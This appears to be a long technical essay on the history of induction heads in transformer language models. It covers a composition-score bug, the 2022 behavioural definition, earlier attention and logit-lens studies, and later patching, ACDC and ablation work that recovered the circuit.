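A = [ 0  1 ]    B = [ 1  0 ]    AB = [ 0  0 ]    BA = [ 0  1 ]
    [ 0  0 ]        [ 0  0 ]         [ 0  0 ]         [ 0  0 ]
```

AB and BA both have trace 0 and no eigenvalue other than 0, but AB has norm 0 and BA has norm 1. Given a pair of numbers, A moves the second number into first place, and B keeps the first number and erases the second. In AB, B acts first and erases the number that A would have moved. In BA, A moves that number into first place before B acts, so B keeps it. The order determines whether anything gets from one stage to the next, which is what a composition score should measure.

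For K-composition, let W_Q and W_K belong to the later head and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. The library replaced the intended norm with one of two others:

```
intended:   ‖ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V ‖
computed:   ‖ W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ ‖   or   ‖ W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O ‖
```

In the intended product, the two heads meet once, where W_K reads what W_O has written. The reordered products also join W_V to W_Q, which belong at opposite ends of the chain. The effect is easiest to see if we shrink the heads until queries, keys and values have one dimension each. W_Q, W_K and W_V then each read a single direction in the residual stream, and W_O writes a single direction. If we divide by the same norms as in the intended score, what remains is the cosines of the angles between those directions:

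```
intended score  =  |cos(W_K, W_O)|
computed score  =  |cos(W_K, W_O)| · |cos(W_Q, W_V)|
```

The extra factor is close to one when the later head's query reads the same information that the earlier head picked up, as happens in induction, where both are "James". Suppose two pairs of heads both have a true score of 0.8, and the extra factor is 0.9 for an induction pair and 0.1 for a pair that composes for some other purpose. The faulty diagram would show 0.72 for the induction pair and 0.08 for the other pair. Olah's correction describes the same effect in the real model, where the accidental measure responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

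In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The diagram also shows some composition that the original had hidden. Most notably, two of the induction heads draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that induction heads in other two-layer models use such longer matches. The bug affected no other diagram. This bug also didn't affect the eigenvalue tests, because the shortcut is valid for eigenvalues, or the attention patterns, which don't depend on the shortcut.

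The claim that did not hold up was that this model had significant composition of only one type, with only one earlier head. Nanda says on AXRP that the paper's similar statement about small two-layer models in general is probably wrong. Nanda cites work at the research group Redwood Research, in which induction heads did significantly better when they could match several recent tokens. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* likewise reports that the heads in a small model use information from a variety of paths.

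If Olah was already using this library when the heads first turned up, the team happened to search with a statistic that was unusually good at finding induction heads. A correct score would probably have found them too, since their link to the previous-token head survives in the corrected diagram, but it would also have shown more distracting connections. By hiding these, the bug made the puzzle look neater than it was. The bug would also have been hard to catch by looking at attention patterns, which could show that the highlighted heads performed induction but gave no reason to suspect that the diagram had left out other connections.

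### A definition by behaviour

The 2021 paper had no exact definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues admit that the team had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had given the cluster a name. For the 2022 paper they needed something they could apply to models with up to 13 billion parameters, where MLP layers make the analysis of weights and eigenvalues much more complicated. They therefore defined the heads by what they do on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. An induction head has to show two properties:

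- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that came next after an earlier occurrence of the current token or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random because an ordinary copying head can look like an induction head on natural text by attending to words that would fit. In random text, no word fits better than another. Real heads meet the two conditions to varying degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between induction heads and other heads. In a 40-layer model, the team count one head as an induction head although it scores only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.85 for prefix matching. That head also helps to translate between English, French and German.

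This definition seems to describe what the team was already doing. In the November 2021 lecture, Olah had already said that in large models the team usually identified induction heads by their behavior. The definition also let people with no interest in the algebra look for induction heads, and outside researchers soon used it to find them in public models.

The study covered 34 models, each trained once. The team saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training and 14 or 15 of each large one. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, this difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer, and induction heads formed during the same short period.

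To find out whether the heads caused the improvement, the team removed attention heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. They did this only in the small models, which have one to six layers, because larger models have more heads to remove and each test run takes more compute. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. For small models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations as only suggestive evidence that the heads are the main mechanism. For the large models, the evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational.

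The ablations used the decomposition, though not eigenvalues. In the version the team mainly reports, they removed a head but kept the attention patterns of all later heads as they had been in the intact model. Olsson and colleagues present this as an application of their earlier insight that a head's attention pattern can be treated separately from its output. But removing a previous-token head this way leaves its effect on later heads' attention in place, so the results show that the induction heads matter but can't confirm what determines where they attend.

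The team tested that more directly by changing the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number that sets how much the key at each position is blended with the key at the previous position. These "smeared" keys give a single layer the information about preceding tokens that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to provide. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning they normally lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training. The design came from knowing the mechanism, but the requirement that the key carry information about the preceding token can be stated in one sentence of plain English.

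Olsson and colleagues also checked their behavioural scores against the weights. For copying, they used the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues in a head's OV matrix. For prefix matching, they took the term Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W for every earlier head, summed the W matrices, weighting each by how strongly its head attends to the previous token, and computed the trace of the sum. A large positive trace means that the head being tested prefers positions where the preceding token matches the current one. The team reports that in small attention-only models the behavioural scores and their weight-based counterparts "correlate well", but supports this only with plots and gives no coefficient. They measured the earlier heads' attention to the previous token by running the model on an example text, so the prefix-matching measure doesn't come from the weights alone.

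The comparison covers the models whose weights are easiest to analyse, and agreement may well be lower in other models. In GPT-2, for example, the team saw evidence of pointer-arithmetic heads, which would pass the behavioural test but could score poorly on the trace.

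## Which parts of these circuits had been seen before December 2021?

Researchers had been looking at attention patterns for about four years when the 2021 paper appeared. Elhage and colleagues trace the practice to visualisations by Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer. Work from those years is the best evidence of what people could find without the paper's tensor notation. Separate groups described previous-token heads, decoded predictions from a model's middle layers and wrote a transformer as a sum of paths, but nobody seems to have described an induction head.

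### Heads that attend to a neighbouring token

Much of the early work was on BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, so its heads can attend forwards as well as backwards. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) averaged the attention of each of BERT's 144 heads over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. From the attention maps alone, they found four heads that gave more than half of their attention to the previous token and five that gave as much to the next one.

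For Clark and colleagues, attention to a neighbouring word was a side result. They mainly wanted to know if heads track grammar, and this attention made that hard to judge because many grammatical relations hold between adjacent words. Their best head for linking a noun to the noun it modifies was right 70.4 per cent of the time, but always choosing the next word was right 70.2 per cent of the time. They therefore used a baseline that always chooses the word at a fixed offset, which a grammatical head had to beat.

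Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) reported positional heads as a finding in their own right in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They studied translation models, in which an encoder reads a sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They called an encoder head positional if its strongest attention fell on the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. In practice, this position was the token just before or just after. Each positional head's strongest attention weight averaged above 0.8.

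To find out which heads mattered, the team multiplied each head's output by a gate and trained the model further with a penalty on open gates. When they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell only 0.15 points from 29.6. Positional and grammatical heads were removed last. But the encoder kept changing during pruning, and some positional heads began to track grammar as other heads were removed, so a surviving head may not have the same function it started with.

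Others saw the same kind of head. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) plotted attention by distance and found three heads in one early layer that almost never attend to later tokens. Jesse Vig studied GPT-2, which predicts the next token as the Anthropic models do, using BertViz, a tool that draws a line from each token to the tokens it attends to. Vig's *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) gives layer 2, head 2 as an example of a head that focuses on the previous token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), by Vig and Yonatan Belinkov, has a picture of layer 4, head 11 doing the same.

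Those two heads appear again in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), which studies the circuit that completes an acronym from the words it stands for. The paper names three heads, including 2.2 and 4.11, as mainly responsible for moving information from previous words. The numbering appears to be the same, so Vig had visualized two heads of this circuit five years before anyone traced it.

None of this early work established what later layers do with the information that a previous-token head moves. Pruning can show that a head is needed for translation, but not which later component uses its output. Elhage and colleagues argue that anyone who ignores K-composition will misunderstand what the previous-token head is for. They add that gradient-based methods may also miss the connection. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in the key there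 barely changes that attention, so these methods assign little importance to the token before that position, even though the match depends on it.

### Was there an earlier sighting of an induction head?

GPT-2 has induction heads, and people were looking at its attention patterns in 2019. Vig's *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) shows previous-token heads and heads that respond to list items, verbs and acronyms. No induction head has been found among the heads it describes.

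The choice of text may explain why. One of Vig's figures shows thumbnails of 36 of GPT-2's 144 heads on the input "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy". Many of the heads put all their attention on the first token. Vig called this a null pattern and suggested that a head produces it when the property it responds to is missing from the text. Elhage and colleagues report that their induction heads likewise attend to the first token and do nothing when the current token has not occurred before. No token occurs twice in Vig's sentence (GPT-2 has different tokens for "The" and " the"), so an induction head would have shown the null pattern.

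The telltale diagonal stripe appears only if several tokens in a row repeat. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the example of a repeated surname that the tokenizer splits into three pieces, and even that gives only short diagonals. A single repeated word would produce one bright cell, which is easy to overlook.

The closest thing to an induction head in BERT is a head that Clark and colleagues tested on coreference, the task of identifying which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Given a mention such as "she", the head attended most to a correct earlier mention 65 per cent of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word scored 52 per cent, and a simple rule-based system scored 69 per cent. The head therefore matches one position against another, which is half of what an induction head does, but it attends to the earlier mention itself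 rather than to what came after it.

The statement that nobody described an induction head rests on a single query on the preprint server arXiv, for a head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The only results from before 2021 were Vig's three papers. The search did not cover music or code models, where long exact repeats are common and such a head would be easier to notice. An earlier paper may well have a figure showing an induction head that nobody remarked on.

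### Reading predictions from the middle of a model

The behaviour itself had already been noticed. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist gave a 48-layer GPT-2 a short text about the meanings of "plasma". The first sentence contains the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second breaks off after "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top of the intermediate readings only in the very last layers. In a second text, which repeated itself many times, no sign of the pattern appeared in the lower half of the network even after several repetitions.

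An induction head would solve the first text by finding the earlier "say", attending to the token after it and copying "plasma". But the model seemed to have discarded the word, which puzzled nostalgebraist. At every position, the readings stopped resembling the input token almost immediately and became guesses about the next token. By the late layers, the position of the first "plasma" should hold a guess about what follows "plasma", so it was unclear where a later position could get the word from. "I have no idea how it does it," nostalgebraist wrote in the comments.

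Elhage and colleagues supply the missing explanation. They say that information added to the residual stream stays there until some layer deletes it, and that different heads can read different directions of the stream. The word "plasma" can therefore stay in directions that have little effect on the output scores, where the logit lens won't show it but an attention head can still read it. This explanation depends on the stream being a sum, but it can be given without mathematical notation.

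Of everything written before December 2021, nostalgebraist's post comes closest to an attempt to explain induction without the algebra. The attempt failed, but this counts only slightly in favour of the algebra, because nostalgebraist was writing about something else and deliberately looked at predictions instead of attention. Someone who had plotted GPT-2's attention on the plasma sentence might have seen the answer.

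The logit lens relies on the same linear structure as the path expansion. Leaving aside layer normalisation, each reading is the sum of what the embedding and the layers so far contribute to the logits. Subtracting the reading at one layer from the reading at the next gives a single layer's contribution. In May 2021 nostalgebraist released code for examining the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately. One further split would have given each head's contribution. Elhage and colleagues say they started from a similar observation, then decided that the residual stream is not the basic object because it is a sum of pieces that can be traced individually.

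Nostalgebraist had not seen the observation anywhere else, but a commenter later pointed out that *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had used essentially the same technique a few months before. Kao, Wu and colleagues fed each of BERT's hidden layers into its output layer and got the input sentence back. In most of the models they tested, they recovered more than 80 per cent of the tokens from the intermediate layers, with the exceptions of the larger version of BERT and the layer of raw embeddings. They also duplicated layers to make models deeper, which improved some benchmark scores by about a point.

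BERT's layers resembled the input and GPT-2's did not, probably because the two models learn to output different things. At an unmasked position, BERT's correct output is the token already there, while GPT-2's is the next one. BERT's output layer also contains a hidden layer, so its reading of a layer does not split into a sum of contributions as GPT-2's does. Kao and colleagues therefore had the technique without the linear structure that makes it useful for circuits. Still, two unconnected parties arrived at it within a year, using no algebra beyond the model's own output layer, which suggests that this component was easy to find.

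The logit lens was less dependable than it first appeared. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

### How much a head writes, but not what

An attention pattern shows where a head looks, but the head's effect also depends on the vector it moves. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this point by rewriting the output of a head as

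```
y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)        with  f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O
```

Here α_ij is the attention weight and b_V is a bias. Without the bias, f is the map that Elhage and colleagues call W_OV, and the whole sum is A ⊗ W_OV written out position by position. So the separation between where a head attends and what it moves had been published in ordinary matrix notation 20 months before the Anthropic paper.

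Kobayashi and colleagues used it to explain an earlier finding about BERT. Clark and colleagues had found that in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention goes to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. They guessed that a head attends there when its function does not apply. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of α f(x), the vector that the head moves, and found that the separator contributes very little despite its large weights, because f maps it to a short vector. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

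Elhage and colleagues credit this paper when they display the attention of their induction heads. They scale each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so that the heads' resting attention on the first token fades and the matches stand out. The length of f(x) is arguably a safer choice, because doubling W_V and halving W_O doubles the length of the value vectors but changes neither f(x) nor the head's behavior.

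Lengths can't reveal copying, though, because multiplying f by −1 turns a head that promotes the token it attends to into one that suppresses it, without changing any length. To find a copying head, Kobayashi and colleagues would have had to check which tokens f(x) makes more likely, for instance by applying the output matrix to it. nostalgebraist had applied that matrix to a model's intermediate states, but nobody seems to have applied it to f(x) before the Anthropic team did.

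### The algebra without the circuits

Elhage and colleagues credit earlier work for most of their mathematics and name *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, March 2021) as the most striking example. That paper is about a weakness of attention. An attention head replaces each position's vector with a weighted average over positions. If a network only repeats this step, the vectors at all positions become identical. Dong and colleagues prove that this happens extremely fast and that skip connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, can prevent it.

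For the proof they wrote a network made only of attention layers as a sum over paths:

```
output = Σ_paths (P_L ⋯ P_1) X (W_1 ⋯ W_L)
```

Each P is the attention pattern of one head, each W is that head's combined value and output matrix, and X is the input with one row per position. A path chooses one head in every layer or skips the layer, in which case that layer's P and W are identity matrices. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 13 × 13 = 169 paths. One passes through no head, 24 pass through one head and 144 pass through two. Dong and colleagues also point out that the matrices on the left act across tokens while the matrices on the right act on each token separately, which is what ⊗ expresses.

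"Attention Is Not All You Need" described no circuits because it was not concerned with individual heads. Its experiments trained small models to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a point cloud, then tested random samples of paths of each length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, and longer paths did little better than guessing. The paper concluded from this that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks.

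This test would have counted an induction head's contribution as a path of length one. The previous-token head changes where the induction head attends, so its influence is contained in the induction head's P, which the formula takes as given. Elhage and colleagues got a compatible result in their own two-layer model. When they froze the attention patterns and removed every path in which one head passes its output through another's values, the loss hardly changed. The previous-token and induction heads cooperate through the attention scores, and you can see this only by expanding the scores over earlier heads too. Dong and colleagues wrote the score with a combined W_QK but did not expand it this way, so they missed the half of the path structure that contains induction.

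The second paper that Elhage and colleagues name is *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, which proposes a variant of attention in which the heads exchange information. It describes ordinary attention in einsum notation. As *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) explains, an einsum names the dimensions of each array, multiplies matching entries and sums over every dimension that is absent from the result. Shazeer and colleagues first compute the values, the mixtures and the outputs in three separate einsums, then merge such steps into "multi-way" ones. With A for the attention weights, the merged version of these three steps is

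```
Y[n, d_Y] = einsum( A[n, m, h], M[m, d_M], P_v[d_M, d_v, h], P_o[d_Y, d_v, h] )
```

where n is the destination position, m the source position and h the head. For any one head, summing P_v and P_o over d_v gives W_OV, so the line says the same as Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h applied to the input. Shazeer and colleagues wrote the number of multiplications beside each step, because they wanted to know what the computation costs.

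The bilinear form of the attention score was even older. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, a 2019 paper on removing attention heads, writes the score with W_qᵀ W_k between the two vectors. It calls this "bilinear attention" and cites a 2015 paper.

These papers show that someone could derive the main formulas without ⊗ and without finding any circuits. None of these researchers was trying to reverse engineer a head, so this doesn't show that the formulas are useless for finding circuits. Elhage and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their work and earlier studies of attention heads. They wanted a complete account of how the model computes its output, while most earlier researchers aimed to describe attention patterns.

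### An induction program in RASP

Another predecessor, *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) by Gail Weiss and colleagues, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The operation *select* compares a key at each position with a query at each position and returns a table of true and false values. The operation *aggregate* averages values over the selected positions. Together they correspond roughly to one attention head. *Tracr* (2023) later spelled out this correspondence.

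The examples in the paper include a program that reverses a text and one that computes what fraction of the letters are "a". An induction program does not seem to be among them, but the language is sufficient to write one in three lines:

```
prev   = aggregate( select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens )
match  = select(prev, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <=)
next   = aggregate( match, tokens )
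```

The first line gives every position a copy of the token before it. The second selects the positions whose preceding token equals the current token. It also excludes later positions, because otherwise every token would match its own successor. The third line fetches the tokens at the selected positions. For "James Bond smiled because James", *prev* at position 2 is "James", so position 5 selects position 2 and *next* is "Bond". (With several earlier matches the program would have to average words, so it works only if there is one.)

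This program is K-composition in a different notation, because the result of the first *aggregate* becomes the key in a later *select*. It therefore needs two heads in successive layers. Anyone who asked in June 2021 how a transformer could continue a repeated sequence could have worked this out in RASP without linear algebra. The program would have shown them what a transformer can compute, but not that trained models do it this way. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) includes a program in a later variant of RASP for a closely related task, copying a sequence in which no token repeats, but induction heads were well known by then.

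### Who had which component

| Component | Who had it before December 2021 | How they got it | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention | Clark and colleagues and Voita and colleagues (2019); Vig, in GPT-2 (2019) | Attention maps; Voita and colleagues also pruned heads | What later heads use the information for |
| Copying | nostalgebraist, as behaviour only (2020) | The logit lens on repeated text | The heads responsible |
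| Linear reading of outputs | nostalgebraist (2020); Kao and colleagues (2020) had a nonlinear version | Applying the model's output layer to earlier layers | A separate reading for each head |
| Path structure | Dong and colleagues (2021) | Multiplying out the layers in ordinary matrix notation | Paths that run through the attention scores; the roles of individual heads |
| Two-head composition | Dong and colleagues (2021), through values only; Weiss and colleagues (2021), as something RASP can express | Algebra; a programming language | An example in a trained model |

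## Can patching and ablation find induction heads without the algebra?

Before December 2021, nobody seems to have shown one attention head steering another inside a trained language model. Path patching can show this, and from 2022 onwards several teams used it and related methods on induction heads. They all knew the Anthropic papers, so at best they rediscovered the circuit with prior knowledge of it. But we can still follow each search and note where it used the algebra. The experiments also partly contradicted the published circuit.

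### A search that started from a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name when a text begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model scores the right answer, "Mary", above "John" 99.3 per cent of the time, by 3.56 logits on average. The team worked backwards from the answer. To test a connection, they replaced what one head sends along it with what that head sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, then measured how much the score gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank.

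1. They looked for heads that affect the output directly and found name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it.
2. They looked for heads that affect the queries of the name movers. Four heads stood out. These attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John".
3. They traced the inputs of those four heads and found that the values mattered most. Four earlier heads supplied them, all acting at the second "John". Two of these attend to the first "John". The other two, heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9, counting from zero), attend to the word after it, "went".
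4. They looked for heads that affect the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at "went" and found 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token.

The team first used the term "induction head" at the end of step 3, when they recognised the attention pattern from the 2021 paper. They then looked for the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on "through key composition". Up to that point they had used two facts about the model, that its components' outputs add together and that each head has separate queries, keys and values. Using these facts doesn't require multiplying a head's matrices.

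The team relied more on the published account in step 4, since they knew from it to look at the keys and what to expect there. They would probably have reached the same result without it, because in step 3 they had already tested the queries, keys and values of the heads they were tracing. Running the same tests on heads 5.5 and 6.9 would have led them to 2.2 and 4.11. Vig had visualized these two heads in 2019, and patching showed what a later head does with their output.

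Prior knowledge mattered more for working out what the heads were. Copying "went" to the output would not help in this sentence, and the model instead uses heads 5.5 and 6.9 to mark the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues patched in the output of these heads and of the two that attend to the first "John". When that output came from sentences with the names in altered positions, it caused at least 88 per cent of the drop they got from patching the four heads of step 2. Output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. Someone seeing these heads for the first time might have called them "heads that locate the first mention" and never tested them on repeated text.

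Wang and colleagues tested the heads for induction because the Anthropic team had published a test for it. On a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once, heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. They were also among the 20 that most raised the score of the correct next token. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model.

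Patching also helped to decide between K-composition and pointer arithmetic, which can't be distinguished by attention patterns alone. Pointer arithmetic would work through the queries, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched the queries of heads 5.5 and 6.9. This evidence, which didn't require computing a composition score, favours K-composition for these heads on this task.

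Patching shows that the keys need information from heads 2.2 and 4.11, but not how the later heads compare that information with the current token. The random-token test suggests that they match identical tokens, and examining the weights could show whether this holds across the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues say that a full validation would include the parameter analysis from the 2021 paper, which they left out for lack of time.

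This case therefore grades as informed, with most of the mechanism established. The team knew of induction heads but was not looking for them, so the case is stronger evidence than a search that begins with the expected pattern. The paper defines W_OV and W_QK in its background section and uses the OV matrix to check the name movers, so the team had the mathematics available. The symbol ⊗ appears only once, in a formula in an appendix on GPT-2's architecture, and deleting it would not have changed any of the experiments.

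Path patching draws on ideas that were available before the Anthropic paper set out the algebra, although nobody had combined them in this way. The method needs the additive residual stream, for which later users cite Elhage and colleagues, but *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) credits the idea that residual networks decompose into a sum of paths to work from 2016. Wang and colleagues describe their technique as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis, which other researchers had applied to language models in 2020.

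### A search by program

A person who knows what an induction head looks like may stop searching when one turns up. An algorithm has no such expectation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the manual procedure into a program called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, then goes through the nodes from the output back to the input:

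1. For each edge into the current node, replace the signal on that edge with its value on a corrupted text, in which the behaviour under study does not occur.
2. Measure how much further the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

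The remaining edges are the proposed circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Induction was another test task, in a smaller model that had to complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Conmy and colleagues claim to have rediscovered the known circuits for five other tasks, but they judge the induction circuits by how few edges they contain and how closely they reproduce the full model's predictions. ACDC did slightly better than two competing methods on circuits with more than 20 edges. A small part of the model can therefore reproduce the behaviour, but this score doesn't show whether that part is a previous-token head feeding an induction head's keys. On the grades used here, the search was formalism-free and established only the behaviour.

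Automated search could have provided the strongest evidence, since the search step cannot depend on having read about K-composition. People still have to choose the task, but they could have done that before K-composition was described. When nostalgebraist wondered in 2020 how GPT-2 repeated the word "plasma", the text was already a usable test case, but there was no method for tracing connections.

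ACDC also still requires human judgment. Its results depend heavily on the corrupted text and the measure of success, and on the induction task they also depended on the order in which it tested the edges into a node. On two tiny models built to run a known program, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. It also returns the circuit's connections without explaining them, so a person must still work out what each surviving head does.

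### A kind of head that the 2021 paper did not describe

A search is more convincing as a means of discovery if it finds something its users had not already read about. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studies how models copy words made of several tokens. A token-level induction head would copy "waxwing" one token at a time, as "w", "ax" and "wing". The team suspected that other heads copy the word as a unit.

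Feucht and colleagues tested this in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Each prompt contained a run of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, so the model should predict "waxwing" next. In a corrupted version, other tokens replaced the whole first half, which left nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token of the intact prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one. If this raised the probability of "ax", the second token of "waxwing" and so two tokens ahead, the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find token-level heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

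Averaging the results over 1,024 words and names gave each head one score for copying concepts and another for copying tokens. The two scores were uncorrelated and picked out largely different heads. As a control, the team checked whether any head also raised the probability of a random token two places ahead. Some did, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so the concept heads are not simply copying whatever group of tokens comes next.

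Token heads attended to the next token to be copied, as expected, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between a head's causal score and the matching attention score was 0.63 for tokens and 0.44 for concepts. These correlations are moderate, so ranking heads by attention alone would give a noticeably different list from ranking them by causal score.

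Ablation separated the two groups further. With the concept heads removed, Llama-2-7b got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. With the token heads removed, it could no longer copy nonsense but kept its other abilities. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because either group can do it. When the team removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased it. When given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8b wrote an equivalent one-line expression. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

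Feucht and colleagues used no products of weight matrices in their search, though they started from the published description of induction heads and asked whether a version existed for whole words. The concept heads they found were new, so the study is better evidence for the power of patching than rediscovering a known head would be. It explains less about mechanism. The scores show what a head contributes and where it attends, but don't identify the earlier heads that its attention depends on.

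### Starting from the published score

Most later work on induction heads doesn't need a search like this, because it ranks every head by the behavioural definition from 2022 and studies the top ones. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, did this at the time of publication and found candidates in public models, including head 20 in layer 21 of the largest GPT-2.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) adapts an experiment from research on human memory, in which people recall the items of a list. A model reads 500 common words in random order, then reads one word from the middle of the list again. The team records the probability the model gives to each other word as the next one. People tend to recall a word's neighbours on both sides. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word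 that had immediately followed the repeated word in the list, which is what induction would produce. Llama showed almost no preference.

Bajaj and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by running each model on 1,000 tokens repeated once and measuring how strongly each head attended to the token after the current token's earlier copy. They then removed heads, starting with the highest-scoring. In a second task, the models saw several lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and had to copy a new list. The instruction-tuned Llama followed a letter with the correct next one with probability 0.98. Removing 50 high-scoring heads lowered this probability to 0.28, but removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

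Other results from the same experiment are less clear. The base version of Llama scored 0.46 without 25 random heads and 0.54 without 25 high-scoring ones, so removing the random heads did slightly more damage. With 100 heads removed, the instruction-tuned Qwen scored 0.25 without its induction heads and zero without the random ones, but by then the model is probably too damaged for the comparison to mean much. The induction score may also not separate heads well. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, it averaged 0.50 over the heads with a standard deviation of only 0.08, so many heads near the top of the ranking must have scores similar to those further down.

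The study is informed and concerns only behaviour. Its users needed a formula for averaging attention weights but did not need to know how an induction head works. The study provides almost no evidence on whether the algebra was necessary for finding the heads.

### Why removing one head at a time can fail

Ablation is the simplest intervention. An uninformed team might remove each head in turn and see which removals stop the model from repeating text. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) show how this plan can go wrong in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a two-layer attention-only model on a small matching task. The model receives two handwritten characters, each with a randomly assigned label, then one of the characters again, and must give its label. Because the labels change with every example, the model can't memorise them and has to use the labels given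 earlier in the input.

The model solved the task 99.99 per cent of the time, and all eight heads in its second layer developed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of the seven weaker heads made almost no difference, and removing the strongest lowered the score only to about 98 per cent. From these ablations alone, someone might conclude that seven of the heads do nothing and that the eighth hardly matters.

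Singh and colleagues then removed every second-layer head except one. The strongest head on its own also reached about 98 per cent, and several others did well. Heads performed better the more strongly they attended to the correct label. The second-layer heads were therefore redundant, and so were the previous-token heads in the first layer. The team identified three previous-token heads by their attention patterns, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads by itself.

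Real language models also have spare heads that can take over when another is removed, so removing heads one at a time can miss a circuit. Feucht and colleagues avoided much of this problem by inserting a head's output into a corrupted run, which tests whether the head can help rather than whether the model needs it. Removing many heads at once also helps, but it risks breaking other things.

### Does intervention recover the same circuit?

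If the published account of induction is right, replacing the relevant heads with simple idealised versions should reduce the model's performance only a little. Adam Scherlis, of Redwood Research, tried this in two-layer attention-only models and reported the results in a comment that the Anthropic team published with their 2022 paper. He found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. He then replaced a head's attention scores with ideal ones and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the head.

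For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the difference in loss. For the induction head, Scherlis used a simple rule in which the head attends to the first token of the text and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and this recovered about 65 per cent. Letting the head also match two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the difference unexplained.

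The previous-token head is therefore almost purely a previous-token head, at least in these models, while the induction head does more than strict induction. Scherlis also analyzed the weights algebraically, and reports that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit and that the OV circuit copies tokens, with some blurring between words of similar meaning. The weight analysis and the interventions both showed the same main connection, and the interventions also gave an estimate of how much it accounts for.

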